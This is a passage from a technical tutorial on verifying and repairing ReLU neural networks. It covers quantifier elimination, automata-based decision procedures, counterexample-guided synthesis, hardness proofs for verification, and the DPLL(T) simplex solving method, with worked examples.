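Repair is harder than verification in two ways. Cohen and Stricman state that quantifying over the weights moves the robustness problem from NP to Σ2, which researchers believe to be harder. The weights also become variables, so the formula contains products of variables and is no longer linear. For real-valued weights, it isn't obvious that the problem stays within Σ2, because equations with products can have irrational solutions.

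### Eliminating quantifiers

Bollig proves that any first-order statement about ReLU networks translates into linear real arithmetic, and that this theory is decidable even when quantifiers alternate. One way to decide it is quantifier elimination, which replaces a formula with an equivalent one that has fewer variables.

As an example, take the running example with x2 = 0, so that its output is x for an input x between 0 and 1. Suppose that a repair may only add a bias b to the output, and that the result must be at most 0.9, as in Property B. Such a repair exists if

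∃b ∀x (0 ≤ x ≤ 1 ⇒ x + b ≤ 0.9)

A method known as Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes x as follows:

1. Rewrite "for all x" as "there is no x that violates": ∃b ¬∃x (0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1 ∧ x + b > 0.9).
2. Turn each condition into a bound on x. The lower bounds are 0 ≤ x and 0.9 − b < x, and the upper bound is x ≤ 1.
3. Compare the bounds. A suitable x exists exactly when every lower bound is compatible with every upper bound. Here that means 0 ≤ 1, which is true, and 0.9 − b < 1, which is the same as b > −0.1.
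4. Apply the negation from step 1, which leaves ∃b (b ≤ −0.1).

This is true, so a repair exists, and the formula without its quantifier describes all of them. The same biases work on the whole unit square, where the largest output is 1. But the repaired network no longer computes the maximum, and a bias of −100 would meet the specification too. Cohen and Strichman therefore look for a repair that changes only a few weights and keeps the network's decisions as close as possible to the original.

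Step 3 makes the method computationally demanding. If half of the conditions are lower bounds and half are upper bounds at each elimination, 12 conditions can become 36 after one elimination, 324 after two and 26,244 after three. Variables defined by an equation take much less computation, because the method can substitute them away. In a ReLU network, it can do this for all the hidden values once every phase is fixed, but there may be 2^300 combinations of phases to go through. Cohen and Stricman tried quantifier elimination on their nonlinear repair formulas and found that it didn't scale even to their small models.

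### Deciding formulas with automata

Bollig's own proof that linear real arithmetic is decidable instead uses Büchi automata, which have finitely many states and accept an infinite string if some run on it passes through a final state infinitely often. The proof writes each real number as an infinite binary string, such as +10.1000… for 2.5. It places several numbers on parallel tracks with their binary points aligned, and an automaton reads the tracks together, one column at a time.

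The construction follows the structure of the formula:

- **Arithmetic:** small automata check whether one track equals another, is at most another, or is the sum of two others. For addition, the automaton reads the leading digits first, so it has to guess each carry and check the guess in the next column. Multiplication by a constant reduces to repeated addition.
- **Connectives:** "or" becomes the union of two automata, and "not" becomes the complement, an automaton that accepts exactly the strings that the original rejects.
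- **Quantifiers:** "there exists x" becomes a projection, which erases the track for x and keeps everything else. "For all x" is "not, there exists, not", so it takes two complements and a projection.

Some numbers have two binary forms. For example, 0.1000… and 0.0111… both equal one half. The automata must accept every form of a number, so Bollig adds extra tracks and equality checks.

To decide surjectivity, the procedure builds the automaton for N(x) = y and erases the tracks for x and the hidden values. The resulting automaton accepts exactly the values of y that the network can output. Its complement accepts the values that the network can't output, so the network is surjective exactly when this complement accepts no properly formed number. Checking whether a Büchi automaton accepts anything takes time linear in its number of states and transitions.

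Complementing an automaton after a projection can make it exponentially larger, so the number of successive exponential increases could grow with the number of alternations in the formula. As Bollig recounts, Boigelot, Jodogne and Wolper showed that a simpler type of deterministic automaton is always enough, and Klaedtke proved that the smallest such automaton for a formula is at most doubly exponential in the formula's length. Bollig takes these results as a sign that the method may run well in practice. But the bound limits the size of the final automaton, not the time needed to build it, and it gives no practical guarantee for a formula with thousands of weights. The notes use the method to show what is decidable and don't aim for optimal algorithms.

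The method extends easily to richer theories. For example, to require that x is an integer, it is enough to check that the digits after the binary point are all 0 or all 1. Eisinger proved a triply exponential bound on the size of the automata for linear real arithmetic with this extra condition.

### Alternating between two existential queries

Existing verifiers solve existential queries, so another approach is to replace a formula of the form "exists w, for all x" with a series of such queries. This is known as counterexample-guided synthesis. For repair, it keeps a finite list of inputs and repeats three steps:

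1. Search for weights that meet the specification on every input in the list.
2. Fix those weights and search the whole region for a counterexample.
3. If there is none, the weights are a valid repair. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the list and return to step 1.

Both searches are existential. In step 1 the inputs are constants, so if only one layer's weights may change, the formula has no products of variables and stays linear. If step 1 returns "unsat", no values of the adjustable weights meet the specification even on the listed inputs, so no repair exists that changes only those weights.

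In the bias example, suppose the list starts with x = 0. Step 1 might return b = 0.9, and step 2 might find the counterexample x = 1, where the output is 1.9. Once both inputs are in the list, step 1 can only return biases of at most −0.1, and step 2 confirms any of them.

The loop may also never end. Step 2 could return x = 0.5 instead of 1, after which step 1 might choose b = 0.4. The next counterexamples could be 0.75, 0.875 and so on, with biases 0.15 and 0.025, approaching −0.1 but never reaching it. Requiring step 2 to return the worst violation solves the problem here, since that is always at x = 1.

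Researchers use a related method for neural safety certificates in control. A certificate is a network that marks out a set of safe states for a system such as a robot. Every state in the set must obey the safety constraints, and the controller must keep the system inside the set. Finding a certificate therefore means finding weights that work for all states. The toolkit cersyve first trains a certificate in the ordinary way and also offers adversarial and verification-guided training.

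Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that cersyve's developers built from these certificates, with a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each control task. Each network already includes the controller and a model of the system, so checking it takes an ordinary query over one network. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. This would be expected if every pre-trained certificate failed and every fine-tuned one held, but the report doesn't give results for each certificate.

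Training isn't a complete search, so if it fails to produce a valid certificate, one may still exist. Cohen and Stricman avoid this weakness by giving the whole repair formula to an SMT solver instead of alternating between verification and retraining. But their method handles only networks with up to a few hundred parameters, while the cersyve networks have between 1,000 and 4,000.

### Recurrent networks and sequences of any length

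Feed-forward networks take an input of fixed size. A recurrent network reads a sequence of vectors x1, x2, … one at a time and updates a hidden state h after each:

h_t = ReLU(A·h_(t−1) + C·x_t + b)

It computes its output from the last hidden state. A spam filter that reads an email word by word can work this way.

For sequences of exactly five vectors, the negated specification is an ordinary existential formula containing five copies of the layer. A specification for sequences of any length has one such formula per length, and it fails if any of these infinitely many formulas is satisfiable. A solver can try lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, and will eventually find a counterexample if there is one, but will run forever if there isn't.

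A better encoding can't solve this problem in general. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU hidden units and a sigmoid output, whether any sequence over a finite alphabet gives an output of at least 1/2 (the emptiness problem). Linear real arithmetic is decidable, so no algorithm can turn every such network into a sentence of that theory that is true exactly when such a sequence exists.

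The proof starts from a puzzle that is known to be undecidable, Post's correspondence problem. Each letter of an alphabet comes with two bit strings, and the question is whether some sequence of letters spells out the same string both ways. Suppose that the letter a has the strings 10 and 101, and the letter b has 11 and 1. Then the sequence ab is a solution, since 10 followed by 11 and 101 followed by 1 both give 1011. The proof turns any such puzzle into a recurrent network in four steps:

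1. **Store a string as a number.** Start with p = 0 and, for each bit u, replace p with (p + u)/2. For 1011 this gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and finally 0.8125. Bollig first recodes the puzzle so that every string starts with 1, which ensures that different strings give different numbers.
2. **Compare the two strings.** A probabilistic automaton, which moves between states at random, can be in its accepting state with probability exactly p. Combining the automata for the two strings gives one that accepts with probability q = (p1 + 1 − p2)/2. This is exactly 1/2 when the two strings are equal.
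3. **Turn equality into a threshold.** Another automaton accepts with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 and reaches 1/4 only at q = 1/2.
4. **Simulate the automaton with a network.** Each hidden neuron stores the probability of one state. The automaton has a different transition matrix for each letter, while the network has only one matrix A, so Bollig first splits the states until each can be entered by only one letter. The matrices then no longer overlap, and their sum can serve as A. Every neuron has a bias of −1, which the input cancels only for neurons that belong to the current letter. The others receive a number that is at most 0, and the ReLU sets them to 0.

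The output neuron subtracts 1/4 and applies the sigmoid, which is at least 1/2 exactly when its input is at least 0. The network therefore outputs at least 1/2 on some sequence exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The result applies to the whole class of networks, so a verifier can still settle particular ones. Bollig notes that researchers have developed verification methods for restricted or simplified recurrent networks. The proof also relies on hidden values with unlimited precision, since p needs one more binary digit for every bit it stores. Emptiness becomes decidable if the hidden units use a step function with only the values 0 and 1, because there are then finitely many hidden states. Bollig leaves the proof as an exercise. Rounding on a real computer has the same effect in principle, but 100 hidden values of 32 bits each have 2^3200 possible combinations, which is too many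 to enumerate.

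## ReLU networks: existential linear arithmetic and its complexity

A query on a feed-forward ReLU network is an existential formula of linear real arithmetic with rational constants, so it is always decidable. The formula combines linear atoms, which compare a weighted sum of variables with a constant, as in 3x − 2y ≤ 5. Writing it down takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network, so almost all the difficulty is in deciding it.

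### Membership in NP

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every input with the answer "yes" has a short certificate, which is evidence that an efficient algorithm can check.

A counterexample is the natural certificate for a query. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out a gap in this argument. A certificate has to be short, but the argument does not rule out a network whose only counterexamples have an enormous number of digits.

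Their own proof guesses the phases of the ReLUs instead:

1. For each ReLU, guess whether it is active or inactive. For an ACAS Xu network this takes 300 bits.
2. Replace each ReLU's disjunction with the linear constraints of the guessed phase.
3. Solve the linear program that results, which takes polynomial time.

The query is satisfiable exactly when some guess gives a solvable linear program. The same idea works for any existential formula of linear real arithmetic. The algorithm guesses whether each atom holds, checks that these truth values make the formula true, and uses one linear program to find out whether some point agrees with all the guesses.

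Linear programs don't allow strict inequalities such as y > 0.9, but one extra variable s can handle them. Each condition of the form a > b becomes a ≥ b + s, and the linear program maximizes s subject to s ≤ 1. The strict conditions are satisfiable together exactly when the largest s is positive. For Property B, if we guess that the first two ReLUs of the running example are active and the third is inactive, the output is x1 and the negated post-condition becomes x1 ≥ 0.9 + s. The largest possible s is then 0.1, for example at the input (1, 0.5).

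This proof also gives the bound that was missing in 2017. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Every false specification of this kind therefore has a counterexample of polynomial length, so guessing the input works after all. Sälzer and Lange prove the same for every activation function with finitely many linear pieces.

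### The reduction from 3-SAT

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Proofs of hardness usually translate a known NP-hard problem into the new one. Here the known problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation.

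The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and builds the formula from four small pieces called gadgets:

- **Negation:** 1 − r turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.
- **Clause:** 1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3). If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one literal is 1, the ReLU receives at most 0 and the gadget outputs 1.
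- **Conjunction:** the sum of all clause outputs, which equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause holds.
- **Zero-or-one test:** ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5. This is the distance between r and 0.5, minus 0.5, so it is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1.

Take the formula (X1 ∨ X2 ∨ X3) ∧ (¬X1 ∨ ¬X2 ∨ X3). Its two clause gadgets are

c1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)
c2 = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − x1) − (1 − x2) − x3) = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1)

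The network outputs y = c1 + c2 and the three test values t1, t2 and t3, using eight ReLUs in all. The query is y = 2 ∧ t1 = 0 ∧ t2 = 0 ∧ t3 = 0, with no pre-condition. Four inputs show how it behaves:

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | c1 | c2 | y | Each test value | Satisfies the query? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
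| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | no |

The first row corresponds to X1 true and the others false, which satisfies the formula. In general, the query's solutions are exactly the satisfying assignments, so a solver that decides the query also decides the formula. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs, and constructing the network takes polynomial time.

The last row shows why the network needs the zero-or-one test. With every input at 0.5, every literal, negated or not, is also 0.5, so the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5 and every clause gadget outputs 1. Without the test, even unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas would give satisfiable queries.

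### The repaired proof and its stronger versions

The original proof by Katz and colleagues failed at this point, although the theorem is correct. Their test was ReLU(ε − r) + ReLU(r + ε − 1) for a small constant ε, and they claimed that for r between 0 and 1 its output lies between 0 and ε only if r is within ε of 0 or 1. But at r = 2ε, both ReLUs are inactive when ε is small, so the output is 0. Sälzer and Lange show that for any ε up to 1/2 the output lies between 0 and ε on the whole interval, so the test excludes no value of r between 0 and 1. A later, extended version of the Reluplex paper repaired the test but still lacked the bound on the length of the counterexample.

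Sälzer and Lange published their corrections first in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), together with the stronger result in its title. One hidden layer and one output are enough. For the two-clause formula, the network is

F(x) = |x1 − 0.5| + |x2 − 0.5| + |x3 − 0.5| − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1)

where each absolute value stands for two ReLUs, as in the zero-or-one test. For inputs between 0 and 1, the absolute values add up to 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1, and each clause that fails then subtracts 1. The formula is satisfiable exactly when F reaches 1.5 somewhere on the unit cube. The corresponding specification, that F stays below 1.5 there, has the same form as Properties A and B: a range for each input and a limit on one output.

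The problem also stays NP-hard when all weights and biases are restricted to zero, one negative number and one positive number, for any choice of the two nonzero numbers.

Verification remains hard even when the input region is simple. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that it is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output over any fixed set of inputs that contains an open set, such as a tiny ball. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), verification is also as hard as in the general case for ReLU networks with four neurons per layer, if they can be deep.

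Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum output of a ReLU network to within any fixed multiplicative factor, however large. Therefore, unless P = NP, a relaxation that always runs in polynomial time cannot guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum.

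These theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks are usually easier than networks built from 3-SAT formulas. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs in the ACAS Xu networks during the search. But because the problem is NP-hard, every complete verifier needs more than polynomial time on some queries, unless P = NP.

### Proving a specification is coNP-complete

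The specification fails exactly when the query is satisfiable. Deciding whether the specification holds is therefore the complement of an NP-complete problem, which makes it coNP-complete.

When a specification is false, there is always a short certificate that a solver can give its user, either a counterexample or the list of phases. There may be no short certificate that a specification is true, because the obvious proof has to rule out every combination of phases. If every true specification had one, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists think unlikely. A later section covers the proofs that solvers can produce.

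Some properties with alternating quantifiers are no harder to decide than existential ones. Surjectivity is an example for ReLU networks with one output, where Froese, Grillo and Skutella reduce it to two existential questions. Such a network N is surjective exactly when N0, the same network with all biases set to 0, has a positive output for some input and a negative output for another.

This works because removing the biases changes the output by at most a fixed amount, however large the input is, and because without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. One positive output therefore leads to arbitrarily large ones, and likewise for negative outputs. The running example has no biases, and N(1, 1) = 1 and N(−1, −1) = −1, so it is surjective.

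### Cases that take polynomial time

A network without ReLUs computes a single affine map, and its query is a linear program if the pre-condition and the negated post-condition are conjunctions of linear atoms. The same holds if each ReLU stays in one phase throughout the input region. Katz and colleagues mention earlier verification work that relied on this by considering only very small regions.

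With k ReLUs, a verifier can try all 2^k combinations of phases and solve a linear program for each. Sälzer and Lange note that this takes polynomial time if k stays below a fixed number, however large the rest of the network is. Ten ReLUs give at most 1,024 linear programs, and three hundred give up to about 10^90. Only ReLUs that can change phase within the region count towards k. For Property A only the first ReLU can, so two linear programs are enough. Much of the progress in solvers comes from proving that phases are fixed, as later sections describe.

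### Why few inputs help

The reduction from 3-SAT uses one input per variable, so its networks have many inputs. A network with few inputs can be easier to verify, because most combinations of ReLU phases never occur.

Each ReLU in the first layer changes phase along a hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs. These hyperplanes divide the input space into regions, and within a region no first-layer ReLU changes phase. For fixed d, n hyperplanes in d dimensions create O(n^d) regions. The three ReLUs of the running example change phase along the lines x1 = x2 and x2 = 0, which make four regions, although three ReLUs have eight combinations of phases. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 ReLUs and five inputs, so it creates at most 2,369,936 regions, compared with 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations of phases.

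Froese, Grillo and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It starts with the whole input space and goes through the hidden layers in order. Within each region found so far, the next layer's ReLUs receive affine functions of the input, so their boundaries are hyperplanes, and the algorithm cuts the region along them. At the end the network is affine on every region, so the specification can be checked by solving one linear program per region and per inequality of the post-condition. For n ReLUs per layer, d inputs and h hidden layers, the running time is n^(h·d) times a polynomial in the size of the problem instance.

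This bound is polynomial for any fixed number of inputs and layers, but the exponent grows with both. For ACAS Xu, the exponent is 6 · 5 = 30, and a more careful count gives at most about 2 · 10^38 regions, which is far fewer than 2^300 but still too many to enumerate. For an image with 784 pixels, the input dimension is too large for the bound to be useful.

Having few inputs doesn't make verification easy if the network is deep, since every layer can cut each existing region again. Froese, Grillo and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has a positive output is NP-hard even with one input, if the number of layers is unlimited. Surjectivity is easy to decide for one-input networks, because running N0 on 1 and −1 is enough.

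### Can the number of inputs leave the exponent?

An algorithm with running time n^d becomes impractical much sooner than one with running time 2^d · n, although both are polynomial for fixed d. Parameterised complexity studies this difference. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) with respect to d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a polynomial whose exponent doesn't depend on d, where f may grow arbitrarily fast.

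There is an algorithm of this kind for checking whether a single ReLU layer is injective, although the problem is coNP-complete. A layer with d inputs is injective exactly when, in every region, the weight rows of the active ReLUs include d linearly independent rows and so determine the input. Froese, Grillo and Skutella search for a region where this fails. At each step, they need to consider at most d + 1 ReLUs as the next active one. Each choice adds an independent row, so the search is at most d steps deep and the running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial. With five inputs that is at most 7,776 branches, while 50^5 is more than 300 million.

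The corresponding algorithm for verification probably doesn't exist. Froese, Grillo and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has a positive output is W[1]-hard with respect to d. An FPT algorithm for this problem would therefore give one for every problem in the class W[1], which most researchers think is impossible. A typical problem in W[1] is deciding whether a graph with n nodes contains a clique of size k, meaning k nodes that are all connected to each other.

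The reduction starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours and looks for a clique with one node of each colour. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and each input's value stands for the node chosen in that colour. The nodes' numbers form a Sidon set, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which all sums of two numbers are different. The sum of two inputs then identifies the pair of nodes, so ReLUs that receive only this sum can test whether an edge connects them. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower otherwise. More hidden layers make the problem hard for higher classes of the same hierarchy.

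### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

W[1]-hardness makes it unlikely that d can be removed from the exponent, but it does not rule out an exponent such as √d, which would be a large improvement. Froese, Grillo and colleagues ruled this out by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In its usual form, ETH states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n. Under ETH, the exponent has to grow in proportion to d, and enumerating regions is essentially the best possible method. Froese, Grillo and Skutella used the same hypothesis to show that checking the injectivity of a layer with m ReLUs takes time exponential in m + d.

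The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation found by an AI model, with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times 2^O(n · log log n / √log n). Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

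The lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have therefore lost their support. They may still be true, since, as Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. But they no longer rule out a verification algorithm with exponent √d. The NP-hardness, coNP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results stand, because their proofs translate one problem into another without using the hypothesis. P versus NP is still open because, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains, the new algorithm is subexponential, which is slower than polynomial.

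A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically make verification faster. The reduction above turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, so a faster verifier would speed up 3-SAT. Using a faster 3-SAT algorithm for verification requires translating the network into a 3-SAT formula. Such a translation exists, because verification queries are in NP, but it has to express the network's arithmetic with true-or-false variables. With 32-bit numbers, one multiplication takes about a thousand logic gates, each with its own variable. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so the formula would have more than ten million variables. Even if the constant hidden in the O is 1, the new algorithm's exponent for that formula is in the millions, while trying every combination of phases gives an exponent of 300.

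Even much smaller losses cancel the gain, because the algorithm improves the exponent only by a factor of about √log n / log log n. A translation that multiplies the number of variables by log n therefore makes the result worse than before. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes this obstacle for graph problems whose solutions must be connected, where the natural translation of connectedness into clauses needs on the order of n log n variables.

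Fortnow gives Subset Sum as another problem that gains nothing from the refutation. It asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, and its best algorithms still take about 2^(n/2) steps. Subset Sum translates directly into a ReLU query. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, the query has three inputs, applies the zero-or-one test to each, and requires 3x1 + 5x2 + 8x3 = 11. The solution is (1, 0, 1). For n numbers the network has 2n ReLUs, so a verifier whose running time is subexponential in the number of ReLUs, and otherwise polynomial, would solve Subset Sum in subexponential time, a breakthrough beyond what the refutation provides.

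Researchers have begun to re-prove the lost lower bounds under other assumptions. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) recovers some of them from the assumption that W[1] problems have no FPT algorithms, and proves seven new ones for graph problems and set systems. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) uses the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. The hypothesis is roughly that no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length n in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new 3-SAT algorithms are too slow to contradict it.

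This hypothesis would still give a strong lower bound for verification. A 3-SAT formula with m clauses has at most 3m variables, so the reduction produces a network with at most 7m ReLUs. A complete verifier that always finished in time 2^(k^0.9) on networks with k ReLUs would decide 3-SAT fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

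## Solving ReLU queries with clause learning and the simplex method

A solver can be fast on a particular query even though the problem is hard in the worst case, and a general SMT solver can take the query for Property A as it stands. Most such solvers divide the work between two programs. A SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, chooses which linear constraints to assume. A theory solver then checks whether any real numbers satisfy all of them. This design is called DPLL(T), where DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, whose search method it extends, and T stands for the theory. Bollig points to DPLL(T) combined with the simplex method for linear programs as the way to decide existential linear real arithmetic.

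### From linear atoms to Boolean variables

The solver begins by replacing every linear atom with a Boolean variable. The disjunction for r = ReLU(z) contains three different atoms:

- P stands for z ≤ 0
- Z stands for r = 0
- E stands for r = z

The remaining comparison, z > 0, is the negation of P, so the disjunction becomes (P ∧ Z) ∨ (¬P ∧ E). SAT solvers work on clauses joined by "and", and this formula is equivalent to two of them, (¬P ∨ Z) ∧ (P ∨ E). They mean that r = 0 if z ≤ 0, and r = z otherwise. Multiplying out a larger formula in this way can produce exponentially many clauses. Tseitin's transformation gives each subformula its own Boolean variable, which keeps the result about as long as the original.

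The three ReLUs of the running example need nine Boolean variables and six clauses. The pre-condition, the affine equations and the negated post-condition have no alternatives, so the solver asserts them once and keeps them throughout. It then repeats a loop:

1. **Choose.** The SAT solver sets a variable to true or false and works out the consequences. If it sets P to true, for example, the clause ¬P ∨ Z forces Z to be true as well.
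2. **Check.** The theory solver tests whether the linear constraints chosen so far have a common solution.
3. **Learn.** If they don't, the theory solver returns a subset that is already contradictory, called an explanation. The SAT solver adds a clause requiring at least one constraint in this subset to be false, and undoes its choices back to the point where the new clause forces a different value.
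4. **Stop.** The answer is "sat" when every clause is true and the constraints have a solution. It is "unsat" when a contradiction remains after the SAT solver has no choices left to undo.

A learned clause follows from arithmetic alone, so adding it never removes a real counterexample, and it applies for the rest of the search. Plain backtracking doesn't record why a combination failed, so it might reach the same contradiction again in other branches.

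### Running the loop on Property A

Suppose that the SAT solver always tries the inactive phase first. The query for Property A, with y > 1 as the negated post-condition, then takes five checks:

| Check | Constraints assumed | Consequence | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 = 0, r2 = 0, r3 = 0 | y = 0 | not all three of r1 = 0, r2 = 0, r3 = 0 |
| 2 | r1 = 0, r2 = 0, z3 > 0 | x2 < 0, outside the unit square | z3 ≤ 0 |
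| 3 | r1 = 0, r2 = z2, r3 = 0 | y = x2 ≤ 1 | not both r1 = 0 and r2 = z2 |
| 4 | r1 = z1, r2 = 0, r3 = 0 | y = x1 − x2 ≤ 1 | not both r1 = z1 and r2 = 0 |
| 5 | r1 = z1, r2 = z2, r3 = 0 | y = x1 ≤ 1 | no choices remain |

The clause from check 2 makes the third ReLU permanently inactive, which removes four of the eight phase combinations. After check 3, r1 = 0 is incompatible with both phases of the second ReLU, so the SAT solver can infer without any arithmetic that the first ReLU, ReLU(x1 − x2), must be active. Checks 4 and 5 rule out the active phase too, so the answer is "unsat" and Property A holds.

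For Property B the threshold is 0.9 instead of 1. Checks 1 and 2 fail for the same reasons as before, but in check 3 the output is x2, which can exceed 0.9, so the solver stops there and returns "sat". The theory solver finds the actual numbers that satisfy the query.

### The simplex method with bounds

In *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (2006), Dutertre and de Moura described a version of the simplex method that suits the DPLL(T) loop. According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, this version became the core module for linear arithmetic in nearly every leading SMT solver.

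The main idea is to rewrite the formula before the search so that every atom limits a single variable. The atom r1 = z1, for instance, is the same as r1 − x1 + x2 = 0. The solver introduces a new variable d1 = r1 − x1 + x2, and the atom becomes d1 = 0, which is a lower and an upper bound of 0. For the running example this gives five equations:

- z1 = x1 − x2
- d1 = r1 − x1 + x2
- d2 = r2 − x2
- d3 = r3 + x2
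- y = r1 + r2 − r3

The other two ReLU inputs need no equation, since z2 ≤ 0 means x2 ≤ 0 and z3 ≤ 0 means x2 ≥ 0. These five equations hold throughout the search, and the SAT solver's choices change only the bounds. Making the first ReLU inactive adds the bounds z1 ≤ 0 and r1 = 0, and making it active adds z1 > 0 and d1 = 0.

The variables on the left are called basic and those on the right nonbasic. The solver stores a value for every variable, initially 0. It always keeps the equations true and the nonbasic variables within their bounds, so only a basic variable can be out of bounds. The check then works as follows:

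1. Find a basic variable that is out of bounds. If there is none, the stored values are a solution.
2. In that variable's equation, look for a nonbasic variable that can move in the direction needed without leaving its own bounds. If there is none, the constraints are contradictory.
3. Exchange the two variables, which is called a pivot. The solver rearranges the equation so that the nonbasic variable is on the left, substitutes the result into the other equations, and moves the offending variable to its bound. Then it returns to step 1.

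A sequence of pivots can in principle repeat forever. Dutertre and de Moura prevent this with Bland's rule, which numbers the variables and always picks the lowest-numbered candidate.

**Strict inequalities.** The previous section handled strict inequalities by maximizing an extra variable s in a linear program. Dutertre and de Moura instead replace y > 0.9 with y ≥ 0.9 + δ, where the symbol δ stands for an arbitrarily small positive number. Every value then has the form c + kδ, and the solver compares two values by c first, then by k if their c values are equal. So 0.9 + δ is larger than 0.9 but smaller than 0.901. At the end, the solver replaces δ with a positive real number small enough to satisfy all the inequalities, which is always possible because there are finitely many of them.

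**Property B, check 3.** The assumptions are r1 = 0, z1 ≤ 0, d2 = 0, x2 ≥ δ and r3 = 0, in addition to the unit square and y ≥ 0.9 + δ. Starting from zero, the solver proceeds like this:

1. The nonbasic variable x2 is below its lower bound, so the solver sets it to δ. Now d2 = −δ and y = 0, and both are out of bounds.
2. To raise d2 = r2 − x2 to 0, the solver can't lower x2, but it can raise r2. It pivots to r2 = d2 + x2 and gets r2 = δ. The equation for the output becomes y = r1 + d2 + x2 − r3, so y = δ.
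3. To raise y to 0.9 + δ, only x2 can move, because r1, d2 and r3 are all fixed at 0. After the pivot, x2 = r2 = y = 0.9 + δ.

Every variable is now within its bounds, with x1 = 0. Since x2 can be at most 1, any δ up to 0.1 works. With δ = 0.05 the counterexample is (0, 0.95), where the network's output is 0.95.

An older approach added an equation to the table for each new constraint and removed it when the SAT solver backtracked. With Dutertre and de Moura's method, backtracking only restores earlier bounds. No pivot is necessary, because values that satisfied the tighter bounds at the last successful check also satisfy the looser ones. With a limit of one hour per problem, their solver failed on 62 of 1,343 benchmark problems, while the best of the other tools that accepted the whole set failed on 229.

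The theory solver can also find consequences before the SAT solver makes a choice, which is called theory propagation. For example, since x2 is at least 0, z3 = −x2 is at most 0, so a solver that derives this skips check 2. Dutertre and de Moura compared three settings in an earlier solver of theirs and found that an incomplete form of propagation requiring little computation performed better than both no propagation and complete propagation.

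### How Farkas' lemma identifies the clashing constraints

In check 5 for Property A, the first two ReLUs are active and the third is inactive, so d1, d2 and r3 are all 0. After pivoting, the equation for the output can be written as

y = x1 + d1 + d2 − r3

The solver needs y ≥ 1 + δ, but y can't rise above 1 because x1 is at its upper bound, d1 and d2 can't rise, and r3 can't fall. The explanation consists of the bounds that block the increase (x1 ≤ 1, d1 ≤ 0, d2 ≤ 0 and r3 ≥ 0) and the bound that y violates. It doesn't include the bounds on x2 or the conditions z1 > 0 and z2 > 0.

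Farkas' lemma guarantees that every contradiction between linear constraints has an explanation of this kind. A set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when someone can multiply some of them by positive numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −1 or 0 < 0. Here all the multipliers are 1:

- r1 − x1 + x2 ≤ 0 (from d1 ≤ 0)
- r2 − x2 ≤ 0 (from d2 ≤ 0)
- x1 ≤ 1
- −r3 ≤ 0
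- −r1 − r2 + r3 < −1 (from y > 1)

On the left every variable cancels, and the right-hand sides add up to 0, so the sum is 0 < 0.

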